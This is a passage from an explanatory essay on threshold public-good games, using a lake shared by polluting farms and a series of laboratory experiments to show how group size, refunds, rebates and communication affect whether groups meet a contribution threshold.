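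Another example comes from Arabian babblers, songbirds that live in groups and post a sentinel in the treetops. When a raptor approaches, the other birds can hide in a thicket or fly up and call at it alongside the sentinel. If enough birds hide, the raptor is better off waiting, since it can catch them when they come out. Peña and colleagues admit that the fit is imperfect. The model leaves out a risk of hiding, since the first bird to leave the thicket is the most likely victim if the raptor attacks.

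In the shirker's dilemma, a larger group makes each player hold back more often in the good equilibrium. Suppose again that each of the six farms starts by holding back with the old probability of 0.94, but only one may go ahead. A farm is pivotal if exactly one of its five neighbours goes ahead. With five neighbours instead of four, the chance of being pivotal rises from 0.20 to 0.23. That makes restraint more attractive, so farms hold back more often, until the probability reaches 0.95.

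The expected payoff nevertheless falls. The lake stays clean if only one farm goes ahead, so a farm that does so depends on all its neighbours holding back, and each newcomer is one more farm that might go ahead too. At a cost of 0.2, the payoff falls only slightly, from 0.780 to 0.778.

An additional player can raise or lower the chance of success, because the fall in the payoff and the rise in restraint affect it in opposite ways. For the lake at a cost of 0.2, the chance of success rises from 96.8% to 96.9% when the sixth farm joins. At a cost of 0.4, it drops from 77% to 75%. Peña and colleagues prove that an additional player raises the chance of success if the cost is low enough, and lowers it if the cost is close to the highest at which the larger group can still sustain restraint. With one permitted defector, a small difference in cost can reverse the effect. As the group grows from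 three players to ten, success becomes steadily more likely at a cost of 0.305 and steadily less likely at 0.31.

The tipping belief changes much more, rising from 0.45 with five farms to 0.54 with six, 0.73 with ten and 0.95 with fifty. In a group of fifty, a farm that expected each neighbour to hold back nine times in ten would still not hold back itself. Peña and colleagues prove that as the group grows, the range of beliefs leading to the good equilibrium shrinks towards zero, although the probability of restraint in that equilibrium approaches one. A small loss of confidence is therefore enough to ruin a lake with fifty farms, even though its best equilibrium looks as safe as that of a lake with five.

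Permitting more defectors doesn't necessarily help. At a cost of 0.2, a good symmetric equilibrium exists in groups of any size if the game permits one, two or three defectors. With four, it disappears in groups of more than 88. With five, it disappears in groups of more than 22, the same limit as in the example where six players must hold back. The limits match because a player is pivotal in that example when exactly five others hold back, and in this game when exactly five others defect. In both games, it becomes harder to hit exactly five as the group grows.

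Adding players does more harm when the required *proportion* stays fixed. Nöldeke and Peña recall Palfrey and Rosenthal's argument that when the threshold grows in proportion to the group, no positive cost is low enough to preserve the mixed equilibria at every group size. If four-fifths of the farms must hold back at a cost of 0.2, a good symmetric equilibrium exists with twenty farms but not with twenty-five. As the group grows, so do both the number of farms that must hold back and the number that need not, and the chance that a single farm will decide the outcome shrinks to zero.

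### Farms that differ or know their roles

All of these results depend on the assumptions that players are identical, choose at the same time, cannot talk to each other and use the same strategy.

Suppose the original five farms have settled into roles, so that everyone knows which four hold back. If four of six are enough to keep the lake clean, the newcomer can use the fertiliser without the others having to change what they do. The four remain pivotal, and the original farms' payoffs stay the same.

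If five of six farms must hold back, the old arrangement fails as soon as the newcomer uses the fertiliser. Either the newcomer or the farm that has been exempt until now must then give it up. Each would hold back if it were sure that the other would not, but each prefers the other to do it. The two are in a game of chicken over the one exemption, and the other four farms depend on the result. Communication could settle the matter, but the model doesn't include any.

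The results can even reverse when costs differ between players and each player knows only their own. Nöldeke and Peña cite a 2002 paper by Johnson on a volunteer's dilemma in which players know only their own costs and benefits. In that game, expected payoffs rise with group size, and the chance of success can rise or fall, plausibly because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of volunteering. Nöldeke and Peña see little hope of extending their proofs to games with this kind of private information. Peña and colleagues leave open whether shirking would still become rarer in larger groups if players could choose how much effort to make.

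Under the selection rule that Myatt and Wallace draw from repeated play, by contrast, restraint prevails in the long run if *kc* is less than 1, however large the whole group is. This result assumes identical players and rare mistakes.

Applied to the lake, this rule nearly reverses the comparison between four of six and five of six. A threshold of four passes the test, so the lake would stay clean with six farms or a hundred. Requiring five of six is borderline, because *kc* is exactly 1. If a seventh farm joins and still only one is exempt, six must hold back, *kc* rises to 1.2, and the lake would be foul nearly all the time. In the best symmetric equilibrium for six of seven, however, the lake is still clean about 97% of the time.

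The symmetric results describe the best outcome a group without assigned roles can achieve, while Myatt and Wallace's rule predicts which equilibrium it will reach. Nöldeke and Peña point out that under this kind of selection the predicted chance of success is always zero or one, so it doesn't decline gradually as players join. Where the number of permitted defectors is fixed, the rule and the rising tipping belief both suggest that restraint becomes harder to sustain as the group grows, even though the best equilibrium barely changes.

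Newcomers who differ from the rest can do more damage. *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) finds that adding one player of the wrong kind can destabilise a successful team. *Evolution in Teams* (Myatt and Wallace, 2003) finds that a successful team can fail after adding a player whose costs are too high for them ever to be expected to contribute, even though the number of contributors required has not changed.

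For example, four farms at the lake might be holding back, which is just enough to keep it clean. The newcomer normally earns too much from fertiliser to give it up, but one year the price of fertiliser jumps and it abstains. One of the original four sees that it no longer needs to hold back and resumes using fertiliser. Then the price falls and the newcomer does the same, leaving only three farms holding back. If one of those three is the next to reconsider, it will see that it is giving up 0.2 while the lake is foul anyway, and it will go back to fertiliser too.

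## How people behave when k of n must act

In theory, five identical farms could save their lake nearly every year or never, depending on what they expect of each other. Experiments can show what people expect of strangers when small sums are at stake.

Most of these experiments use only one or two thresholds. Spiller and Bolle tested every threshold possible in a group of four. They recruited 432 people at two German universities and ran sessions of eight, with a computer randomly splitting each session into two groups of four every round. Each person then chose whether to pay a cost, and all four received a benefit if enough of them paid. Afterwards they learned how many had paid, but not who. Everyone played eight rounds at each threshold, in an order that varied between sessions. A success was worth 40 or 80 cents to each player, and participants earned about 23 euros on average.

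The groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation or settle into a role. That makes the experiment a reasonable test of the symmetric equilibria.

In one treatment, contributing cost every player 0.4 of the benefit. In two others, costs differed among the four members of a group, ranging from 0.225 to 0.3 in one and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the other. The table shows how often people contributed, averaged over the members of a group.

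| Contributors required, out of four | Cost 0.4 | Costs 0.225 to 0.3 | Costs 0.1 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 38% |
| 2 | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 62% | 70% | 77% |
| 4 | 78% | 96% | 93% |

People contributed more often in games that required more contributors. Risk dominance predicts that nobody would contribute in any of the games in the bottom row. Spiller and Bolle conclude that the wish to meet a higher threshold was apparently stronger than the fear of wasting a contribution.

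Payoff dominance predicts contributions better, but still not accurately. At a cost of 0.4, people in the best symmetric equilibrium contribute 26%, 46%, 78% and 100% of the time as the threshold rises from one to four. Participants contributed more than this at the two lower thresholds and less at the two higher ones.

People have contributed less often in some other stag hunts. Spiller and Bolle cite an experiment by Feltovich and Grossman in which people who couldn't communicate contributed only 37% to 45% of the time, in groups of every size from two to seven. Results from two-player stag hunts are also mixed. The high figures in the bottom row therefore can't be taken as typical of every game that requires everyone to contribute.

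### When requiring everyone works better

A higher contribution rate doesn't guarantee more success, because the group also needs more contributors. Spiller and Bolle report contributions rather than successes, so we calculated the success rates in this table from their averages, assuming that the members of a group choose independently.

| Contributors required, out of four | Cost 0.4 | Costs 0.225 to 0.3 | Costs 0.1 to 0.4 |
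|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

At a cost of 0.4, success becomes less likely with each additional contributor required. But in the middle column, groups that needed all four members to contribute did better than groups that needed three.

When all four players must contribute instead of three, a single holdout makes the group fail. A contribution rate of 70% gives a success rate of about 65% when three are required, but the rate must reach 90% to do as well when four are required. Requiring all four also makes free riding impossible, so people contribute more. In the middle column, the contribution rate rose from 70% to 96%, above the 90% needed. At a cost of 0.4, it rose from 62% to 78%, short of the roughly 85% needed to match the success rate with three required.

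The tipping belief may explain why the jump was smaller at the higher cost. When everyone must contribute at a cost of 0.4, contributing is worthwhile only if each of the others is at least 74% likely to contribute. At a cost of 0.26, the average in the middle column, 64% is enough. If people start out expecting about 70% of each other, contributions will rise towards 100% in the lower-cost group and fall in the higher-cost group.

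When three of four players had to contribute, those in the middle column stayed out too often. Again assuming that players chose independently, each was pivotal between 42% and 46% of the time, and contributing cost at most 30% of the benefit, so players who stayed out in the hope that the others would be enough lost money on average.

*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) reports a related pattern in an evolutionary model. When participation is costly enough, low and high thresholds lead to more cooperation than intermediate ones. In the experiment, only the success rate dipped at intermediate thresholds, while contributions kept rising with the threshold.

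The assumption of independence is weakest for the games that required everyone to contribute, because contribution rates differed so much between sessions. At a cost of 0.4, half the sessions played these games among their first two thresholds and half among their last two. People contributed 63% of the time in the sessions that played them early and 93% in those that played them late. Those rates imply success rates of 16% and 73%, which average 44%, not the 36% in the table. In the late sessions, requiring everyone again had a higher success rate than requiring three of four, 73% compared with 53%.

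There were only five early and five late sessions at this threshold, so some of the gap could be chance, although Spiller and Bolle find it statistically significant. The gap suggests that a group can fail a stag hunt at first and learn to play it well, even by practicing games with other thresholds.

### Who contributes

Participants with higher costs generally contributed less often, whereas in the upper mixed equilibrium they contribute more often. In the treatment with the widest spread of costs, when one volunteer was enough, the player with a cost of 0.1 volunteered 68% of the time and the other three between 23% and 34%. When the group needed three contributors, the rate ranged from 93% for the player with the lowest cost to 64% for the player with the highest.

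Visible differences between players seem to help a group settle who should bear the cost. The two treatments with unequal players had about the same average cost, but when three of four players had to act, the implied success rate was 0.78 where costs varied widely and 0.66 where they were close together.

People with the same costs also behaved differently. In 40% of cases, a participant made the same choice in all eight rounds at a given threshold, contributing every time in 26% of cases and never in 14%. This would happen far less often if all players with the same costs randomised with the same probability, and Spiller and Bolle reject every theory that assumes they do.

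Bolle fits the same data with a model that mixes several types of player. Between 10% and 20% of players always contribute, and about 5% never do. Another 10% to 30% aim for the equilibrium that gives the group the highest total payoff, and the rest, more than half, aim for the best of the equilibria that they consider fair. The shares are similar across treatments with quite different costs, which supports the model, but Bolle estimated them from the same choices they are meant to explain.

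A player who had been pivotal in one round was more likely to contribute in the next, especially when success required everyone to contribute. Spiller and Bolle find this surprising, since the next group was a new one. But it may be reasonable, because with only eight people in a session, someone who has just met several contributors is likely to meet some of them again.

Experiments have not clearly shown the predicted effect of group size in the volunteer's dilemma. Bolle notes that larger groups were no less likely to succeed in experiments by Diekmann, Franzen, and Goeree and colleagues.

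### Giving up a gain to prevent a harm

Spiller and Bolle's fourth treatment had the same structure as the lake game with four farms. The option that had been costly in the earlier treatments now earned a player 4 or 8 points, but everyone lost 10 or 20 points if too many members of the group chose it. The cost of holding back was again 0.4 of the benefit.

| Players who must act, out of four | Contribute to obtain a benefit | Hold back to prevent a harm | Implied success, benefit | Implied success, harm |
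|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 53% | 47% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 62% | 59% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Spiller and Bolle compared the two versions in eight tests and found no significant difference in any of them. They concluded that people treat the two as mirror images. But all four averages are slightly lower in the restraint version, and with ten sessions of each version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

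Restraint also became more common with practice. When all four players had to hold back, players held back 48% of the time if they played the game early and 96% of the time if they played it late.

An older experiment had a different result. In *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman had people play in groups of five. Three members had to contribute to provide a good in one version, or hold back to prevent a harm in the other, at a cost of about 0.32 of the benefit. Success held up in the first version but declined in the second. The gap opened after about five rounds and was still growing when the experiment ended after twenty. When they simulated further rounds, the groups that had to hold back typically ended up with no success.

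Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue (2019), in *Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games*, re-examined this disagreement with 180 participants in Britain and China. Groups of five again needed three members to act, and each group stayed together for twenty rounds. Half the participants decided whether to give 6 tokens to a common good, and the other half decided whether to withdraw 6 tokens from it. The benefit was 31 tokens in one set of twenty rounds and 13 in another.

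| | Giving: contributions | Not taking: contributions | Giving: success | Not taking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 31 (cost 0.19) | 73% | 62% | 91% | 79% |
| Benefit 13 (cost 0.46) | 56% | 41% | 65% | 42% |

Groups succeeded less often when members had to hold back than when they had to give. This was true at both benefit levels, and the gap was wider at the lower one. The evidence is not overwhelming, because if each group counts as a single observation, the difference is only marginally significant at the lower benefit and not significant at the higher one. Regressions on all the individual choices give much stronger results.

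Cartwright and colleagues explain the gap with *impulse balance theory*, which holds that after each round people lean towards whatever would have earned them more in that round, and that they respond more strongly to regret at not having acted than to regret at having acted. The active choice is to give in a giving game and to take in a taking game, so a player who held back in vain in a taking game feels a strong pull to take next time.

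The players' next moves fit this account. Some had not contributed or held back when exactly two others did, so their own contribution or restraint would have met the threshold. In the giving version, 34% of these players switched in the next round, compared with 18% in the taking version.

But the theory also predicted no restraint at the lower benefit, where groups still succeeded 42% of the time. Cartwright and colleagues suspect that people get some satisfaction from giving that they don't get from leaving things alone, not that they have a special urge to take.

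That 42% is higher than symmetric equilibrium play would produce. With three of five required, the critical cost is 0.375, so at a cost of 0.46 the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to hold back. Groups that stay together can avoid this outcome by settling into roles.

Cartwright and colleagues suggest that learning may explain why Spiller and Bolle found no such gap. Spiller and Bolle's groups changed every round, so players had no group history to react to, and another experiment that rematched strangers also failed to reproduce the 1998 result. Eight rounds at each threshold may also have been too few, since Sonnemans and his colleagues saw no difference in their first five. The wording may have contributed too. Spiller and Bolle's printed instructions called the options A and B, while those of Cartwright and colleagues described them as giving or withdrawing tokens. No one has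 varied the wording and the matching separately, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

Farms around a lake have the same neighbours every season, so the fixed groups are the closer model. On that evidence, restraint can start as successfully as contribution and still be more likely to decay, especially when its benefit is modest.

### Fear and greed

*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) describes two reasons a player might not contribute. The player may want to free ride if the others succeed, or to avoid losing the contribution and being "suckered" if they fail. These motives are usually called *greed* and *fear*.

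In the lake example, fear applies when two or fewer of a farm's neighbours hold back, and greed applies when all four do. These cases are in different columns of the payoff table, so a change in the rules can remove one motive without affecting the other. Under one possible rule, a fund compensates farms that hold back in vain. Under another, farms that use fertiliser while the lake stays clean pay a levy of 0.2. The table shows a farm's gain from holding back under each rule.

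| Other farms that hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Compensation for failed restraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Levy on free riders | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |

Compensation removes the tipping belief. Even a farm that expects little of its neighbours does better to hold back, as long as it sees any chance of being pivotal. But a farm that expects enough others to hold back without it is still tempted not to, so the best symmetric equilibrium stays at about 0.94.

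With the levy, the farms can reach full restraint, because no farm gains by being the one that goes ahead. But it lowers the tipping belief only from 0.45 to 0.44, and a group that starts below that still ends up with a foul lake.

The two rules also differ in their effect on a farm that expects them to persuade all its neighbours to hold back. Such a farm has a reason to go ahead under compensation, since its neighbours won't need its restraint, but not under the levy.

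Dawes and colleagues tested both kinds of change in the laboratory. Spiller and Bolle describe the effect of refunds in their experiment as positive. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989) studied both motives again in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*. List and Lucking Riley (2002) count the two studies among those that directly compared behaviour with and without a refund.

Researchers use "fear" in more than one sense. As Kurzban (2001) notes, Rapoport and Eshed-Levy meant the wish not to have one's resources wasted. Others mean the fear that fellow players are contributing less. A refund addresses the first fear but doesn't help someone who minds contributing to a successful group while others free ride.

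Spiller and Bolle's two extreme thresholds also allow a comparison of greed and fear as reasons not to contribute. When one volunteer is enough, no contribution can fail, which leaves only greed, and people contributed 36% to 38% of the time. When everyone must contribute, nobody can free ride, which leaves only fear, and people contributed 78% to 96% of the time. This suggests that greed is the bigger obstacle. But the comparison may overstate greed, because some people in groups that needed only one volunteer may have stayed out to avoid duplicating someone else's effort.

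Fear of acting in vain may matter more for restraint than for giving. Cartwright and colleagues report that in the 1998 experiment, players in the giving version were least satisfied when they had not contributed and their contribution would have made the difference. Players in the version about preventing a harm were least satisfied when they had held back in vain. If people feel this way about failed restraint, a few early failures could do lasting damage to their willingness to hold back.

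### Groups that talk

The players in these experiments could not talk. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) proposed that groups that can talk may solve the problem by naming a *minimal contributing set*, which has exactly as many members as the threshold requires. Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, describes their game. Each participant received some money and chose privately whether to contribute it. The group got the good if a fixed number of members, fewer than all of them, contributed.

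Every member of a minimal contributing set knows that it is pivotal. Suppose the five farms agree on which four will hold back, and everyone expects the fifth to use the fertiliser. Each of the four then makes the difference whenever the other three hold back, so at a cost of 0.2 it should hold back if it thinks each of them is at least 58% likely to do so. This threshold is higher than the tipping belief of 0.45 in the original game, but above it, more confidence in the others only strengthens a farm's reason to hold back.

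Naming the four farms in effect turns the lake into a stag hunt for them. Naming also helps when holding back has a cost of 0.5, which is too high for any symmetric equilibrium with restraint. Four named farms would still hold back at that cost if each thought every other named farm was 80% likely to do so.

Spiller and Bolle's results give some reason to expect that naming the three contributors would help a group that needs three of its four members to contribute, since participants did well at moderate costs when all four had to. With three of four required and costs of 0.225 to 0.3, the implied success rate was 0.66. It would have been about 0.87 if the group had named three members and they had contributed as reliably as people did when all four had to. This estimate assumes that people treat an agreed set of three as they treated a rule that required all four, which the experiment did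 not test.

Only four of the five farms need to hold back to protect the lake, so a promise by all five would be weaker than a promise by four named farms. Any one of the five could break its word without harming the lake if the others kept theirs. Four named farms that trust each other don't have this reason to break their word, but the group still has to decide which farm is exempt.

Spiller and Bolle cite the 1983 experiments, and a 1991 experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal, as evidence that communication is important for coordinating a group. Naming the individuals who should act may be impractical in a large group, especially if members know only their own costs. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) analyse schemes that give members an incentive to report their costs honestly and then follow the scheme's instructions. They find that in large groups, a simple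 organisation based on volunteers does nearly as well as the best of these schemes. The best schemes bring substantial gains to groups of limited size in situations where unorganised groups would become almost certain to fail as they grew.

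## Provision points, refunds and graded contributions

If four farms are named to hold back, the fifth gets clean water without giving up any profit. The farms wouldn't have to choose which one to exempt if each could cut back partially. Suppose every farm normally spreads ten bags of fertiliser a season and loses 0.02 in profit for each bag it leaves out, so that using none still costs 0.2. The lake stays clean if the five farms together leave out at least 40 of their 50 bags. Each can then leave out eight, at a cost of 0.16, and end up with 0.84.

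No farm gains if it alone departs from this. A farm that leaves out seven bags saves 0.02 but loses a lake worth 1, and one that leaves out nine gives up another 0.02 without any benefit. In the all-or-nothing game, by contrast, each farm's payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium was 0.78, and the lake was lost 3% of the time.

In a *provision-point game*, each of *n* players receives an endowment *E*, usually of money, and contributes any amount from 0 to *E* towards a target *T*, the provision point. If the contributions reach *T*, every player receives a reward *R*. If they fall short, the contributors lose what they gave. A player who gives *g* ends up with *E* − *g* if the group misses the target and *E* + *R* − *g* if it meets it. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, set *T* above one player's endowment and below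 the group's total endowment, so that no player can reach it alone.

In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the gifts add up to either zero or exactly *T*. If the total lies between the two, any giver could keep the money without changing the result. If it exceeds *T*, someone could give slightly less and the group would still reach *T*. So only two equilibria treat all players alike. In one, nobody gives, because a lone giver would waste the gift. In the other, everyone gives *T*/*n*, which is worthwhile as long as *T*/*n* is no more than *R*.

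There are also infinitely many unequal equilibria, since any division of *T* in which nobody gives more than *R* is an equilibrium. At the lake, four farms could leave out ten bags each and the fifth none, or three could leave out ten each and the other two five each. The farms may still argue about who should do more, but equal shares are an obvious default, which the all-or-nothing game lacks.

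Equal shares require more trust, however. If each farm leaves out either eight bags or none, a single defector brings the total down to 32, so the game becomes a stag hunt. A farm should then take part only if it thinks each neighbour is at least 63% likely to do so, compared with 45% in the all-or-nothing game. Neighbours who suspect a defector can protect themselves by leaving out all ten of their bags, but the defector then benefits without leaving out any.

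### What a refund does at the lake

In the all-or-nothing game, the fund for farms that hold back in vain works as a refund, since a farm gets its 0.2 back if the lake turns foul anyway. Restraint now costs a farm something only when the lake stays clean. The farm gains 1 − *c* if exactly *k* − 1 of the others hold back, loses *c* if at least *k* do, and breaks even otherwise. In a symmetric equilibrium with some restraint, the gain and the loss must balance:

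(1 − c) × Pr(exactly k − 1 others) = c × Pr(at least k others)

For the lake, this is 0.8 × 4*p*³(1 − *p*) = 0.2 × *p*⁴. Dividing both sides by *p*³ leaves 3.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2*p*, so *p* is 16/17, or about 0.94.

With the refund, the equation has only one solution, whereas the corresponding equation without it had a second at 0.45, the tipping belief. When *p* is low, a farm is far more likely to have three abstaining neighbours than four, so the gain outweighs the loss.

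| Cost of holding back | Best *p* without refund | Chance of a clean lake | Best *p* with refund | Chance of a clean lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.94 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.86 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 19% |

At a low cost, the refund makes the good equilibrium easier to reach but barely changes it. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund, in which more players contribute on average. In the lake example, at a cost of 0.2, the refund raises the average number of contributing farms from 4.70 to 4.71. Above the critical cost of 0.42, the refund creates a symmetric equilibrium with restraint where none existed.

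A refund does not reduce greed. At a cost of 0.5, the lake still turns foul a quarter of the time, because each farm pollutes one time in five, hoping the other four will hold back.

Refunds also add equilibria in which restraint fails. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that the pure-strategy equilibria with a refund include all those without one. In the lake example, the added equilibria are those in which one or two farms hold back but fail to save the lake. Those farms lose nothing because of the refund, and no other single farm could save the lake by joining them.

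A farm in that position is indifferent between restraint and fertiliser, so a tiny cost can determine its choice. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of having to walk to the town hall to sign up. If holding back costs a farm just 0.01 that it can't recover, the tipping belief returns at about 0.16. If only half the cost is refunded, the tipping belief is 0.35.

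### The streetlight theorem

Even with refunds, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to give nothing. In the main example in Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), residents give money towards a streetlight, and a collector either builds it or returns the money. Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. If one gives nothing, the other won't want to pay the whole cost alone, so the light isn't built even though it is worth 1.2 to them together. Bagnoli and Lipman argue that reasonable players would not end up in this equilibrium.

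Bagnoli and Lipman first discard *dominated* strategies, those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Giving more than 0.6 is dominated, because a neighbour who does so might pay more for the light than it is worth to them. Once each neighbour expects the other to give at most 0.6, a gift below 0.4 can't get the light built. A larger gift might, and the collector returns it if it doesn't, so each should give at least 0.4. If the two gifts add up to only 0.9, either neighbour would be willing to add the missing 0.1. In the remaining equilibria, the gifts add up to exactly 1.

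The formal version also requires each strategy to remain a best response when other players make rare mistakes. This requirement alone doesn't rule out giving nothing, which is still the best reply if the most likely mistake is for the other neighbour to pay for the entire light. Bagnoli and Lipman consider such a mistake implausible because it means paying 1 for something worth 0.6. They call an equilibrium that passes both tests an *undominated perfect equilibrium*, and they prove that with refunds every such equilibrium is efficient, for any number of players. Without refunds the argument fails because a gift of 0.5 could be lost, which makes giving nothing the safe choice.

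The theorem doesn't predict how the neighbours will split the cost, and two people who each hope to pay 0.45 will have no light until one of them agrees to pay more. It also assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman show that the result still holds with a little uncertainty about this, but they expect that greater uncertainty could lead people to give less and take the chance that others will cover the rest.

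The result also depends on the number of steps. Suppose the neighbours could have two lights, the first worth 1 to each of them and the second worth 0.7. One light costs 1 and both together cost 2.3, so building both is efficient. But if the gifts add up to 2.3, at least one neighbour is giving 1.15 or more. That neighbour could give 1 less and lose only the second light, worth 0.7, so no equilibrium is efficient in a single round of giving. Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy is to collect for one light at a time and stop as soon as a round falls short, so that each round has its own all-or-nothing step. A lake that gets a little worse at 20 bags and much worse at 40 would create the same problem.

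### Refunds in the laboratory

Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 sessions, each with ten Canadian students who stayed together for 14 or 25 rounds. In every round, each student received 10 tokens, and the group had a target of 25, 50 or 75. Only some sessions had refunds, and the reward also varied. Afterwards the students learned the group's total but not who had given what.

The effect of refunds is clearest in the sessions with a target of 75, although there were only seven. All seven lasted 25 rounds and allowed graded contributions.

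| Reward per player | Refund | Average total, first five rounds | Average total, last five rounds | Rounds in which the group met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 35.6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | Yes | 67.1 | 73.8 | 2 |
| 10 | Yes | 67.1 | 65.9 | 3 |
| 22.5 | No | 65.5 | 31.1 | 0 |
| 22.5 | Yes | 71.9 | 72.2 | 10 |
| 32.5 | No | 51.7 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 32.5 | Yes | 71.4 | 75.7 | 9 |

At a reward of 10, contributions collapsed without a refund. In one of the sessions with a refund, they averaged 72.0 tokens over all 25 rounds, three short of the target. Yet each group met the target in just two rounds. The refund protected players from losses but did little to help provide the good. The group without refunds gave about 375 tokens over the session and earned 200 in rewards, so its members would have been better off giving nothing.

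If the players had split the target equally, each would have given 7.5 tokens and received a reward of 10. Cadsby and Maynes suggest that players in both kinds of session tried to get away with giving slightly less than an equal share. Without a refund, the others then stopped giving for fear of losing their tokens. With a refund, they kept trying, and the total stayed just below the target.

Across all rewards, a refund added about 60 tokens to the group's contributions in the last five rounds when the target was 75, and about 24 when it was 50. At a target of 25, it made no statistically significant difference. Players risk little when the target is low, so they have little need for a refund.

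Graded contributions also helped. At a target of 50, groups that could give any amount contributed about 11 tokens more in the last five rounds than groups whose members had to give everything or nothing. Cadsby and Maynes attribute this to the equal split, which is possible only with graded giving. In the sessions that ended close to the target, 45% of players gave exactly an equal share in the first round, but never all ten members of a group at once. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, is less convinced because the comparison pools sessions with different rewards, refunds and lengths. At a reward of 20, the one 14-round graded session and its all-or-nothing counterpart each met the target three times.

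Cadsby and Maynes were surprised at how often players abandoned an equilibrium that met the target, especially one with unequal contributions. The players were presumably trying to push others into giving more.

Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) also tested partial refunds in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*. Each member of a three-person group had 20 points, and members made their choices without feedback. If the group reached its target, every member received half of everything the group had given, including any amount above the target.

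| Target | No refund | Half refund | Full refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 75% | 73% | 82% |
| 39 | 58% | 55% | 82% |
| 57 | 17% | 27% | 55% |

Each success rate is based on 11 or 12 groups, so a difference of ten percentage points amounts to about one group. At the highest target, a player who can give either an equal share (19 points) or nothing should give only if each of the other two players is at least 82% likely to give. A half refund lowers that minimum to 71%, which is still demanding, and a full refund removes it. Feige reports a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, where a half refund seemed no better than none, though only two groups were offered a half refund.

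Rauchdobler and colleagues also had people play without a target, with the benefit rising with total contributions. Without a target or a refund, participants earned 23.2 points on average. Imposing a target of 57 cut this to 7.9, because most groups missed it and lost everything they had given. With a full refund, the target made little difference to earnings. A group that invents a threshold to discourage free riding, like the committee with its quorum, can therefore do itself a lot of harm if it can't refund contributions.

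In other sessions, the groups voted on whether to adopt a target. Among people who had voted for a target that passed, having one more supporter in the group raised the amount they expected the other two members to give by 4.5 points, but raised their own contributions by only 1.8 points. Groups earned no more with targets they had chosen than with imposed ones.

### The step return

Cadsby and Maynes found that groups met the target more often when the reward was larger. The *step return*, a common measure of how much is at stake, is the group's total benefit divided by the target, or *nR*/*T*. In their experiment, at a target of 75, it was 1.33 for the lowest reward and 4.33 for the highest. For the lake it is 6.25, since five farms each gain 1 from restraint that costs 0.8 in total. If the players share the target equally, the step return is 1/*c*.

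The measure comes from a meta-analysis Croson and Marks published in 2000. Success rates in the studies they reviewed ranged from 10% to 82%, according to Rauchdobler and colleagues. According to Feige's summary, groups succeeded significantly more often when the step return was higher, when they had refunds and when they could talk, although only two treatments allowed face-to-face discussion. Larger groups and groups with all-or-nothing contributions succeeded significantly less often. The proportion of the group's endowment needed to reach the target had no significant effect. Croson and Marks also ran an experiment with four groups at each of three step returns, and success rose with the step return.

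The step return also helps explain why experiments on higher targets seemed to conflict. Suleiman and Rapoport found that groups did worse as the target rose. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker found no such effect without refunds, and found more success at higher targets when contributions were refunded. Cadsby and Maynes noticed that Suleiman and Rapoport had kept the reward fixed, so each player's net gain shrank as the target rose, whereas in the other experiment it grew. When Cadsby and Maynes held the net gain constant, a higher target reduced success without refunds but made no significant difference with refunds.

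Feige turns the step return into a prediction. In this model, every player gives either a fair share or nothing, and the chance of success is one minus the tipping belief. With a refund rate *r* and a step return *SR*, this is

1 − [(1 − r) / (SR − r)]^(1/(n − 1))

For the lake with equal shares, the formula gives 0.37 with no refund and 0.46 with half refunds. It gets the direction of several effects right, but its figures can be far off. For Cadsby and Maynes's groups with a target of 50, a reward of 40 and no refund, it predicts a success rate of 21%, but the two groups that could give any amount succeeded 36% and 60% of the time. With full refunds it predicts certain success. The groups that hovered below 75 contradict this, and Feige accepts that the model doesn't apply there.

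### Rebates and bonuses

Players may give too little because they worry about giving too much. A *rebate* addresses this by dealing with contributions above the target, unlike a refund, which applies when contributions fall short. In *Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good*, Marks and Croson compared three rules, all with full refunds if the target was missed. The organiser kept any surplus, returned it to the givers in proportion to their gifts, or spent it on something else that benefited the group. In their example, a New York green-energy scheme, the surplus could go towards planting trees.

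Contributions were highest when the surplus went to a further benefit and lowest when the organiser kept it. Marks and Croson recommend that policymakers spend the surplus on a further benefit. The effect of this rule on success is less clear, since they say only that the success rate was as high as under the other rules. Feige notes that proportional rebates led to slightly less success than no rebate, perhaps because people have less reason to aim for the exact target if they get any surplus back. Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem still holds under proportional rebates, and under any others that never return more than an extra dollar for an extra dollar given.

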